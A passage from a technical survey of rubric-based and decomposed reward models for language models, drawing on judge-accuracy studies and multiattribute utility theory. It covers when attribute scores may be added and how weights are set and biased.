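| The reference | 93.3 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| Both | 80.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

Splitting the answer into claims did worst on incomplete answers. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing. Splitting the reference instead puts the missing claims on the list. In smaller tests, telling the judge to consider completeness didn't close the gap between splitting the answer and the holistic rubric. On misconceptions, where the judge has to notice a contradiction, splitting the answer worked at least as well as the holistic rubric for all four judges Zhang tried.

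The ranking also depends on whether incomplete answers count as supported. Zhang relabeled 60 examples by hand and accepted nine such answers. One gave the Thirteenth Amendment's ratification date but omitted its passage through Congress, which the reference covered. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer narrowly beat the holistic rubric for all three judges, and splitting the reference came last. The methods differed by only a few examples, and one person assigned the labels.

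Rubrics written from a reference answer, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, resemble the split reference. If the reference for the dosing question warns about liver disease, a criterion can catch an answer that omits the warning. They can also be too strict with good answers that differ from the reference. When Zhang had models write fresh answers to 50 ASQA questions, judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, although nobody had verified that those answers were complete.

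In all four of Zhang's designs, the judge gave the final label itself and no formula combined the separate checks. The experiment therefore shows how splitting affects a judge's accuracy but doesn't test the additive rule.

### Attribute scores compared with overall scores

Language models often agree with people more closely on overall scores than on individual attributes. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best model reached 0.60 on overall essay scores, compared with 0.41 on trait scores in a dataset with three traits and 0.32 in one with six. It also marked traits such as grammar more harshly than people did.

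The three datasets had different writers, tasks and scales, so the number of traits may not be the cause. The comparison is also weak evidence about a decomposed reward, because the figures measure agreement on each trait separately. A sum of several mediocre scores can be more accurate than any one of them, and Kucia and colleagues did not compare such a sum with a holistic score for the same essays.

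Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, came closer to a matched test. They compared how people and models ranked texts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. On one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.44 for overall quality and between 0.36 and 0.50 for five attributes judged separately. On another set, it was 0.70 for overall quality and between 0.63 and 0.67 for the attributes.

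Huynh and colleagues think the complexity of the overall judgment explains the difference. The first set's holistic instructions involved several complicated decisions, so there was more to gain from splitting them. They also compared the two formats on instruction following, using the same requirements in both. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.54 for the overall rating and 0.46 for separate yes-or-no questions. They suspect the separate questions did worse because the score was the share of requirements met, which ignores how much each requirement matters.

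### One criterion per request or the whole rubric at once

A developer who scores criteria separately can still send them to the judge in one request. In Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following test, doing so reduced agreement from 0.46 to 0.17 for GPT-4o and from 0.45 to 0.17 for a Llama model, because both became strongly biased toward answering yes. On essays, separate requests also did better in most comparisons, but the differences were much smaller. Peng and colleagues likewise found that batching criteria saved computation but lost some accuracy.

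Newer judges seem to depend less on whether they see a rubric's criteria one at a time or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 5,003 answer-and-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled datasets. The judges returned one verdict per criterion in both formats. Of the 27 comparisons between formats, 16 showed a difference within 5 percentage points, 7 were inconclusive and 4 showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once improved two judges' accuracy by about 6 points on essays by English learners, but lowered one judge's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and another's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies.

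Some disagreement between the formats is noise. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical whole-rubric requests, between 7% and 14% of the verdicts changed. Using separate requests multiplied the number of requests by 4.9 but the cost by only 1.2 to 1.8, mainly because the judges reason and write about every criterion in either format.

These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that separate requests halve the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch counted correct verdicts on individual criteria, whereas the halo effect concerns whether errors occur together. If separate requests make a judge's errors more independent, the total becomes more accurate even if accuracy per criterion stays the same.

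Errors that judges share are harder to remove. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts without writing any reasoning. On a sample of Jev's most confident mistakes, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Pooling the judges' verdicts did not reliably improve on the best single judge.

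### Why the results differ by task

Splitting a judgment into separate criteria helps when it makes the judge look for something it would otherwise overlook, such as the missing half of an ASQA answer. It also helps when the overall judgment involves many separate decisions, as with Huynh and colleagues' most complicated essay instructions. When the overall judgment is already simple, splitting replaces one easy decision with several that can each go wrong. The location of the evidence also matters, since a judge can count the artifacts in an exhibition proposal from a short list but may have to read the entire record of a coding session to decide whether an agent followed one rule throughout.

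The human labels also affect which design appears more accurate. People's attribute scores can contain halo. In Sunkavalli's data, the human scores for the Portuguese essays had a residual correlation of 0.48, higher than 11 of the 12 language models. A judge that rates grammar without regard to the quality of the argument may agree less with the human grammar scores even if its own are more accurate. Studies that measure agreement with such labels can therefore understate the benefit of scoring attributes independently.

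## When attribute scores may be added together

Even when every attribute score is accurate, their sum can rank answers wrongly, for example when the value of one attribute depends on another. In the early 1960s, economists and psychologists began working out the conditions under which a sum can represent preferences, and decision analysts built a practical method on their results. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) set out the standard account in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of a textbook that Wiley published the next year.

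### Preferential independence

An additive value function has the form

$$v(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, v_i(x_i)$$

where x_i is the level of attribute i, v_i converts that level into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the weights λ_i add up to 1. The additive rule for rubrics is the simplest case, in which each attribute has only two levels.

The main condition for adding attribute scores is preferential independence. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if people's preferences among options that differ only in that set do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to decisions with multiple criteria, gives the example of diners who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. Their preference between wines depends on the main course, so wine is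 not preferentially independent of the main course.

The condition must hold for every set of attributes as well as for each attribute alone. For the pair of clarity and completeness, this means that if readers would accept a certain loss of clarity for a certain gain in completeness in a correct answer, they must accept the same trade in an incorrect one. When the condition holds for every set, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer (2021) explain in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that preferences over three or more attributes fit an additive value function if and only if the attributes have this property.

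With ten attributes, an analyst doesn't have to check all 1,022 such sets. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, describes a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman that if two overlapping sets are preferentially independent, so are their union, their intersection and the parts they don't share. Checking a chain of nine overlapping pairs is therefore enough.

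Two attributes need an extra condition. The only sets to check are then the single attributes, and those checks reveal nothing about tradeoffs. Bouyssou and Pirlot use the Thomsen condition. With x, y and z as levels of one attribute, a, b and c as levels of the other, and ~ for indifference, it requires that

$$(x, a) \sim (y, b) \;\text{ and }\; (y, c) \sim (z, a) \;\text{ imply }\; (x, c) \sim (z, b)$$

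Any sum satisfies this, because adding the first two equations and canceling y and a leaves the third.

Both results also assume that attributes vary finely enough for a gain on one to match a gain on another exactly. Rubric criteria with two or three levels don't, and preferential independence is then no longer sufficient. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove this with an abstract example, which can be restated for answers that are right, partly right or wrong and have good, fair or poor clarity. Readers always want more correctness and more clarity, but they also prefer:

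- a right answer with poor clarity to a wrong answer with good clarity
- a partly right answer with good clarity to a right answer with fair clarity
- a wrong answer with fair clarity to a partly right answer with poor clarity

Each level of correctness and clarity appears once among the preferred answers and once among the rejected ones. If a sum of attribute scores represented these preferences, each preferred answer would have a higher sum than the answer it was preferred to. Adding the three resulting inequalities would give the same total on both sides, and that total would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

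### Compensation

Every weighted sum allows compensation, in which high scores on some attributes make up for failure on another. If attribute scores range from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, complete failure on an attribute with weight λ lowers the total by λ, and the other attributes can contribute up to 1 − λ. Only a weight above one half guarantees that an answer that completely fails on that attribute scores lower than one that fully succeeds on it. In a rubric with ten criteria, the crucial one would have to outweigh the other nine combined.

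*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) illustrates the problem with wealth and breathable air. If the value of each rises in a straight line, a fixed amount of money makes up for each lost unit of air, however little air remains. A curved value function can make each unit of air worth far more when little is left. But when every score is limited to the range from 0 to 1, even a complete lack of air lowers the total by only air's weight. Preventing compensation without giving one attribute most of the weight requires a different rule, such as a minimum score.

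### A preference that no sum can represent

Changing the weights can't help if one attribute improves or worsens an answer depending on another attribute. In the dosing example, detail improves a correct answer by explaining how to take the drug safely, but it can make a wrong answer more misleading by making the wrong dose look well supported. If readers rank four answers from best to worst as right and detailed, right and brief, wrong and brief, and wrong and detailed, no weighted sum of correctness and detail can reproduce that ranking.

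If an additive value function fits, with v_c for correctness and v_d for detail (weights included), the two right answers require

$$v_c(\text{right}) + v_d(\text{detailed}) > v_c(\text{right}) + v_d(\text{brief})$$

and therefore v_d(detailed) > v_d(brief). The two wrong answers require

$$v_c(\text{wrong}) + v_d(\text{brief}) > v_c(\text{wrong}) + v_d(\text{detailed})$$

and therefore v_d(brief) > v_d(detailed), which contradicts the first result. Giving correctness 99% of the weight would put both right answers above both wrong ones, but the sum would still misrank one of the pairs or score its two answers equally.

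A formula with an interaction term can represent the ranking. With c = 1 for a right answer, d = 1 for a detailed one, and 0 otherwise, one choice is

$$r = 0.2 + 0.6c - 0.2d + 0.4cd$$

This gives rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in the readers' order. A product also works if wrong answers get a negative score. Scoring correctness as +1 or −1 and multiplying by 1 + d gives 2, 1, −1 and −2.

With the interaction, adding detail to an answer that has probability p of being right changes the expected reward by 0.4p − 0.2, so a policy should add detail only when p is above one half. Under a sum with any positive weight on detail, adding detail always raises the expected reward.

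### From ranking answers to averaging rewards

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer, so two reward formulas that rank the answers identically select the same one. Training a policy raises the average reward of the answers it produces, and that average depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one policy always earns 0.6 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The first has the higher average. Squaring every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, but the averages become 0.36 and 0.5, so the second policy now has the higher average.

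Decision analysts face the same issue with risky choices, for which they use a utility function whose average value ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney (1971) introduced this condition in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a certain outcome is a gamble without uncertainty, but the reverse doesn't hold.

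Adding utilities requires the still stronger condition of additive independence, which means that people care how likely each level of each attribute is, but not which levels occur together. Suppose two policies are each right half the time and detailed half the time. One gives details only when it is right, and the other only when it is wrong. Any additive reward gives both policies the same average, although most users would much prefer the first.

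Weaker conditions lead to more flexible formulas. The most general of the three standard forms is the multilinear one:

$$U = \sum_i k_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} k_{ij} u_i u_j + \dots + k_{12 \dots n} \, u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n$$

Here each u_i is the utility of one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and the k's are constants. The multiplicative form obtains all the interactions from a single additional number k:

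$$1 + kU = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + k \, k_i u_i), \qquad 1 + k = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + k \, k_i)$$

The second equation determines k from the other constants. If the k_i add up to 1, k is zero and the formula becomes the additive form, U = Σ k_i u_i.

| Form | What must hold | Constants for n attributes | For 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Additive independence | n | 10 |
| Multiplicative | Every set of attributes is utility independent of the rest | n, which determine k | 10 |
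| Multilinear | Each single attribute is utility independent of the rest | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |

The multiplicative form is easier to justify than the table suggests. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) states that with three or more attributes, the utility function is either multiplicative or additive if one attribute is utility independent and every pair containing it is preferentially independent. With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

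For example, suppose a right but brief answer has utility 0.6, a wrong but detailed one 0.1, and a right and detailed one 1. The equation then gives k = 5, and detail adds 0.1 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to a right one. But the multiplicative form can't make detail harmful, because utility independence doesn't allow preferences to reverse. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, give the exact requirement: with the other attributes fixed at any levels, the total coefficient on an attribute's utility must not be negative. The interaction formula above fails this requirement because its coefficient on detail, 0.4c − 0.2, is negative for wrong answers.

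The multilinear form quickly becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. Keeney describes a study in which 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers used a multilinear function with eight constants, compared its predictions with each pilot's choices in 40 pairs of situations, and found the results satisfactory. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics have 7 to 20 criteria, so the multilinear form would require between 127 and 1,048,575 constants. Ha and Haddawy report that analysts usually abandon the form when there are more than three attributes. They believe analysts often assume that the conditions for a simpler formula hold even when the evidence is against it.

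### Scoring each attribute on its own scale

Even when preferences fit an additive function, scoring the attributes separately may not produce it. Smith and Dyer's paper grew out of an argument about a US Air Force model that added up 134 attributes. In their main example, a person values a life by its quality q times the square root of its length l in years, with consumption held constant here for simplicity. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that ranks lives the same way:

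$$\ln q + 0.5 \ln l$$

But an analyst who asks for the quality halfway between 0.2 and 1 will probably be told 0.6, because the product rises linearly with q when the length of life is fixed. The logarithmic sum needs an answer of about 0.45. Adding the natural scores can therefore misrank lives. One year at quality 1 has a value of 1, and 16 years at quality 0.4 have a value of 1.6. If each attribute's natural score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a maximum life of 50 years, the equally weighted totals are 0.57 and 0.41, which reverses the order.

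Difference independence requires an improvement on one attribute to be worth the same at every level of the others. Length of life and health violate this condition, because an extra year of life is worth more in good health. Smith and Dyer advise checking difference independence separately from preferential independence. The same problem can arise when a judge rates clarity from 0 to 1 without considering correctness. The clarity scores may be sensible on their own but unsuitable for adding to other scores.

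### Preference dependence and statistical correlation

Preferential independence and correlation between attributes can each occur without the other, although people often confuse independent preferences with uncorrelated attributes. Preferential independence describes what people want, while correlation describes which attribute levels tend to occur together in a particular set of options.

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing among five offices whose rents rise with their size, from $1,500 a month for 500 square feet to $1,900 for 950. Although size and rent are strongly correlated, the consultant always wants more space and lower rent, whatever the other attributes are. In the detail example, correctness and detail can be uncorrelated, with right and wrong answers equally likely to be detailed, and still no sum represents the readers' preferences. Removing correlated criteria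 from a rubric may reduce double counting, but it doesn't make the remaining scores suitable for adding.

Correlation does matter when people compare policies by their average attribute scores. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) gives an example in which one plan is better on average on every attribute but worse overall. The table applies the paper's numbers to two policies, where overall quality is correctness times clarity.

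| Answer | Correctness | Clarity | Quality | Share, policy 1 | Share, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but unreadable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Clear but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Middling on both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 | 1/2 |

Policy 1 averages 0.50 on both attributes and policy 2 averages only 0.42, but every answer from policy 1 is worthless. Ha and Haddawy prove that a policy with higher averages on every attribute can't be worse overall if the utility function is additive, or if each attribute is utility independent and the attributes are statistically independent in both policies' answers. A developer who tracks average scores during training relies on one of these assumptions.

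### Testing independence

Analysts test preferential independence by repeating a tradeoff question with other attributes changed. For a small office with no services, Bouyssou and Pirlot's consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. An analyst can then ask about a large office with full services. If the answer is no longer 78%, the tradeoff depends on size or services, and a sum of separate attribute scores can't represent the consultant's preferences.

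These questions can also expose faults in the attribute list. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes an engineering consultancy that had assumed an additive function with twelve attributes. Most pairs of attributes seemed to pass the test. But while checking one attribute, the ability to attract shareholders' investment, the planning committee realized that retained earnings and pay already covered it, and removed it.

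In the standard test for additive independence, a person compares two coin flips. One gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. The other gives the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other, or the reverse. Someone with an additive utility function is indifferent between the two flips. *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997) offers an alternative for people who find gambles confusing. If the multiplicative form holds, two tradeoff judgments are enough to tell whether the utility function is additive, however many attributes there are.

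Researchers could run a similar test on a reward model by editing an answer into four versions, right or wrong and brief or detailed, and calculating

$$r(\text{right, detailed}) - r(\text{right, brief}) - r(\text{wrong, detailed}) + r(\text{wrong, brief})$$

An additive reward gives zero, apart from noise, and the interaction formula above gives 0.4. If a holistic reward model gives about zero across many prompts, it hasn't learned this interaction, so it has no advantage over a sum in this respect. A decomposed reward model that sums its scores can give a nonzero result only if one attribute affects the score for another, as in the halo effect.

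Existing preference data can also be used to test whether attribute scores may be added. Each comparison between scored answers becomes an inequality. Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend using linear programming, a standard optimization method, to check whether any additive function satisfies all the inequalities. Annotators sometimes contradict themselves, so a few violations are weak evidence against adding scores. It would be fairer to fit one model with interaction terms and one without, then compare their predictions on new pairs.

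When preferences fail the test, many decision analysts blame the choice of attributes and redefine them. A rubric could replace "detail" with "correct and relevant detail", so that padding a wrong answer earns nothing. The scores can then still be added, but the judge has to check correctness when scoring detail, so a mistake about the dose affects both the correctness and detail scores.

### How far an approximation can be trusted

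Defenders of additive models reply that the conditions don't have to hold exactly. Keeney suggests that the additive and multiplicative forms may be good approximations even when their assumptions fail, and that analysts can use different functions for different ranges of the attributes. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of course notes, recommends the additive form as a first approximation for complex problems.

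The detail example shows how good such an approximation can look. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and half of both the right and the wrong answers are detailed. The least-squares additive fit to the interaction rewards is then r = 0.04 + 0.80c + 0.12d.

| Answer | Share of answers | Interaction reward | Additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, detailed | 40% | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Right, brief | 40% | 0.8 | 0.84 |
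| Wrong, brief | 10% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, detailed | 10% | 0 | 0.16 |

The approximation explains 94% of the variation in reward. It correctly ranks 97% of randomly drawn pairs of answers that differ in quality, and its only error is ranking detailed wrong answers above brief ones.

That mistake is small on average but can dominate training on hard prompts. If a GRPO group contains two brief and two detailed answers, all wrong, the additive rewards differ only by level of detail. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 0.12 into advantages of +1 for the detailed answers and −1 for the brief ones, so training on such prompts teaches the policy to elaborate on its wrong answers. The interaction rewards would reverse the signs of these advantages.

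Decision analysts usually apply an additive model to options that already exist. The consultant is choosing among five fixed offices, so the formula can misjudge any other office without affecting the choice. A policy generates new answers, and training reinforces those that the formula overrates. People who write clear and complete answers often get the facts right too, so a test on ordinary answers contains few cases in which excellent prose offsets a serious error in the total score. If a policy's prose is easier to improve than its accuracy, training can make such cases common.

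## How weights are set and what they do

An attribute's influence on an additive reward depends on both its weight and how much its score varies between answers. The nominal weight is the number in the formula. The effective weight is the attribute's actual influence on differences in reward, which can differ greatly from the nominal weight.

### Weights and ranges

Suppose a developer gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and style a weight of 0.2. Among the answers to one prompt, correctness scores range from 0.90 to 0.95 and style scores from 0.1 to 0.8. Going from the lowest score to the highest adds 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the reward for correctness and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for style. Style therefore moves the reward 3.5 times as much, even though its weight is a quarter as large. The most correct answer gets a reward of 0.78 if its style is the worst in the group, while the least correct answer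 gets 0.88 if its style is the best. For correctness to match the influence of style, the weights would have to be about 0.93 for correctness and 0.07 for style.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the correctness scores are so close together, which the developer can't tell from the scores alone. If the answers are almost equally correct, style is the main remaining difference and should decide which one scores higher. But if the judge gives similar scores to answers that differ greatly in correctness, much as Sunkavalli's models compressed the gap between weak and strong essays, the developer is rewarding style by accident.

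Yes-or-no criteria always run from 0 to 1, but their spread still varies. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1 − p)). With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an Essential criterion that 98% of answers meet contributes a standard deviation of 0.14 to the weighted sum, and an Optional one that half of them meet contributes 0.15. (When only one criterion varies within a GRPO group, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight entirely.)

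Decision analysts remove the ambiguity by defining each attribute's weight in terms of its range. In *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-attribute Utilities*, Fischer (1972) makes the weight proportional to the change in overall value when the attribute moves from its least to its most valued state and everything else stays fixed. Changing an attribute's scale therefore requires a new weight. If the developer stretches both scores in the example to run from 0 to 1, keeping the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 would produce a different reward. The weights that preserve the original ranking are 0.04 and 0.14, or 0.22 and 0.78 when rescaled to add up to 1.

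Swing weighting turns this definition into a question people can answer. The analyst asks someone to imagine an option at the worst level on every attribute and to choose the attribute they would most like to raise to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. The person rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

For the dosing question, a person might give 100 points to a swing from the wrong dose to the right one and 25 to a swing from muddled to clear prose, which gives weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for clarity. If an earlier check has removed every answer with a wrong dose, and the rest differ only in how they round it, the smaller swing in correctness might get 10 points, and the weights become 0.29 and 0.71. The person cares about correctness as much as before, but the remaining answers differ less in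 it. Asking "How important is correctness?" can't capture this change because the question doesn't specify a range.

### Errors people make when setting weights

People pay too little attention to ranges even when the question mentions them. In both experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), direct ratings of importance didn't respond to the range. Swing weights and weights derived from tradeoffs did, but less than theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested, though the error was smaller when the researchers inferred weights by regression than when they asked for ratios directly. The paired comparisons of the Analytic Hierarchy Process are also less sensitive to range than swing or tradeoff weights, according to *An investigation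 of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*.

Rubric labels such as "Essential" and "Important" are direct ratings of importance, the kind of rating that didn't change with the range in the 1995 experiments. A language model that assigns these labels before the policy has answered can't measure how much the answers will vary on each criterion.

People also give an attribute more total weight when it is split into parts, which decision analysts call the splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. The bias appeared with several weighting techniques, and was somewhat smaller when the weights were derived from overall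 judgments.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. Suppose someone's real weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for style, and they adjust only halfway. With two attributes, the weights start at 0.5 each and end at 0.65 for correctness and 0.35 for style. If style is split into clarity, tone and formatting, the four weights start at 0.25 each. Correctness ends at about 0.53, and the three parts of style together end at about 0.47.

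The size of the bias in any one person is less certain. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that group averages don't describe individuals and tend toward equal weights anyway. If half a group strongly favors one attribute and half the other, the average makes them look equally important. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute sometimes lowered its weight. The paper suggests that people's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes rather than how strongly they prefer one to another.

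### Near-duplicate criteria

Splitting a rubric into criteria can distort the reward even when each criterion is judged correctly. If a rubric has one criterion for correctness and three for "clear", "easy to follow" and "well organized", all weighted equally, three quarters of the reward goes to roughly one quality. An answer tends to meet all three or none, so they act like a single criterion with triple weight.

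The rubrics in Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Many Voices, One Reward*, show how this happens. A language model writes a list of criteria in each of five roles, such as user, domain expert and educator, and weights each criterion from 1 to 3. The method then pools the lists. One prompt asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ exchange. Of the nine criteria printed for it, one rewards acknowledging that covering every company is impractical, and another rewards acknowledging that the request is too broad or infeasible. Each has a weight of 3 out of a total of 25, so one sentence in an answer can earn 24% of the reward. If the rubric had only one of the two criteria, the same sentence would earn 14%.

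Fu and colleagues remove criteria only when the wording is identical. They keep near-duplicates because a model that merges criteria could introduce its own bias, and because agreement between roles may show that a criterion matters. The second reason would be stronger if the roles were different people, since agreement among five prompts to the same model can come from the model's habits as easily as from a real need. Still, the pooled rubrics identified the preferred answer more often than the strongest rival method in every test, by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points, so on fixed answers the benefit of broader coverage outweighed any harm from double counting.

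### Equal weights and expert judgment

If people set weights this badly, a developer might reasonably weight everything equally instead. The best-known defense of equal weights is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979). Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from the same information. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, with regression weights tested on cases not used to fit them.

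| What the prediction was about | Human judges (average) | Random positive weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

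Equal weights beat the average judge every time and the regression three times out of four. Even random weights did better than the judges, provided each had the right sign. The variables first had to be on a common scale, since adding raw test scores to grade averages would be meaningless.

Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which information to look at but poor at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded several features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

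This supports decomposing human judgment but applies less directly to a holistic reward model. Dawes also reports that a linear model fitted to a judge's own decisions usually predicts better than the judge, apparently because the model applies the same policy every time. A reward model trained on annotators' choices is also fitted to its judges' decisions, so it may already have some of this advantage.

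The regression did worse than equal weights mainly because its weights were unstable. Dawes estimates that regression weights need 15 or 20 observations per variable to do better. Moderate changes to the best weights also barely affect the predictions. In Fischer's simulations with uncorrelated attributes, the order of the weights mattered more than their exact values. With five attributes, the total values from steep weights (81, 49, 25, 9 and 1) had a correlation of 0.97 with those from milder weights in the same order (9, 7, 5, 3 and 1), but only 0.74 with those from equal weights.

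The most direct test of weighting methods against people's own preferences gave a less favorable result for equal weights. Schoemaker and Waid (1982), in *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, had 70 people evaluate hypothetical college applicants described by two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. They set each person's weights in five ways:

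- regression on the person's overall ratings of 10 or 15 applicants
- tradeoff questions of the kind Keeney and Raiffa recommend
- repeated comparisons of the attributes in pairs
- dividing 100 points among the attributes
- equal weights on standardized scores

The researchers then used each set of weights to predict the person's choices in 20 new pairs. The methods produced systematically different weights, but the first four predicted about equally well on average, and clearly better than equal weights.

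The two results are compatible because the targets differ. Dawes mostly predicted outcomes such as grades, which the judges knew little about. Schoemaker and Waid's 1982 experiment predicted each person's own preferences, which that person partly knows. Reward models usually predict preferences too, so the 1982 experiment is the closer comparison, although it had only four attributes and its applicants were not competing to exploit the formula.

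### Why conflict between attributes makes weights matter

The correlation between attributes largely determines how much is lost by using equal weights. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for two attributes with equal variance. If the true weights are w and 1 − w and the attributes have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the true values and the equally weighted ones is

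$$\frac{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}}{\sqrt{1 - 2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)}}$$

For true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, this gives:

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between true and equally weighted values |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.5 | 0.76 |
| −0.75 | 0.60 |
| −0.93 | 0.36 |

When attributes rise and fall together, any positive weights rank the options in nearly the same way. When one rises as the other falls, equal weights make them cancel, and the total is a poor guide to which option is better. McClelland calculates that, at a correlation of −0.93, ignoring the less important attribute is better than using equal weights if the more important one should have a weight above 0.58.

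He argues that conflict between attributes is normal in real decisions. Nobody needs a formula to reject an option that is worse than another in every respect. Once those options are gone, each remaining one is better than any other on some attribute and worse on another, which tends to make the correlations between attributes negative. For two attributes, he estimates that the correlation typically lies between −0.7 and −1.

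Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, illustrate the effect with eight imaginary cars scored at random on four attributes. Among all eight, every pair of attributes has a positive correlation. Four cars are dominated, and among the other four, one pair of attributes has a correlation of −0.89. For a buyer whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the top two cars are:

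| Car | Scores | Value with true weights | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37, 77, 99, 96 | 65.1 | 77.3 |
| Car 3 | 89, 85, 28, 63 | 78.7 | 66.3 |

Equal weights select car 2, which is worth 17% less to the buyer than the best choice. Yet the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.90 across the four cars, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the best car is selected.

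In one case that Dawes presents as a success for equal weights, the weights were a political compromise rather than a close approximation to anyone's preferences. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and left the weights to the policymakers. The policymakers couldn't agree, so the researchers weighted the three equally and found a bullet that was better than the existing one in every respect, which the city adopted. But McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between stopping power and low risk of injury. Because these two goals conflicted so strongly, the ranking of the bullets depended heavily on the weights.

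A language model's answer can improve on one attribute while getting worse on another. For example, a more complete answer may also be longer and harder to follow. Best-of-n sampling makes this problem worse as n grows, because the candidates for the highest score are increasingly answers that no other sample beats on every attribute.

### Weights in reward models

A developer with a fixed list of attributes can estimate the weights from people's choices by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted sum as the score. Fitting automatically adjusts for differences in the attributes' score ranges, since an attribute whose scores fall in a narrow range gets a larger weight if people care about it. But the weights are fitted to the answers in the training comparisons and can reflect accidental associations in them, as the length bonus did in the holistic example. Fitting also requires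 enough comparisons. By Dawes's rule of thumb, if each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each would need between 105 and 400 comparisons.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Haoxiang Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. One part of the model scores an answer on 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network takes only the prompt as input and produces weights that add up to 1, so a request for code can get different weights from a question about safety. The developers trained the attribute scorers first, then fitted the second network to people's choices.

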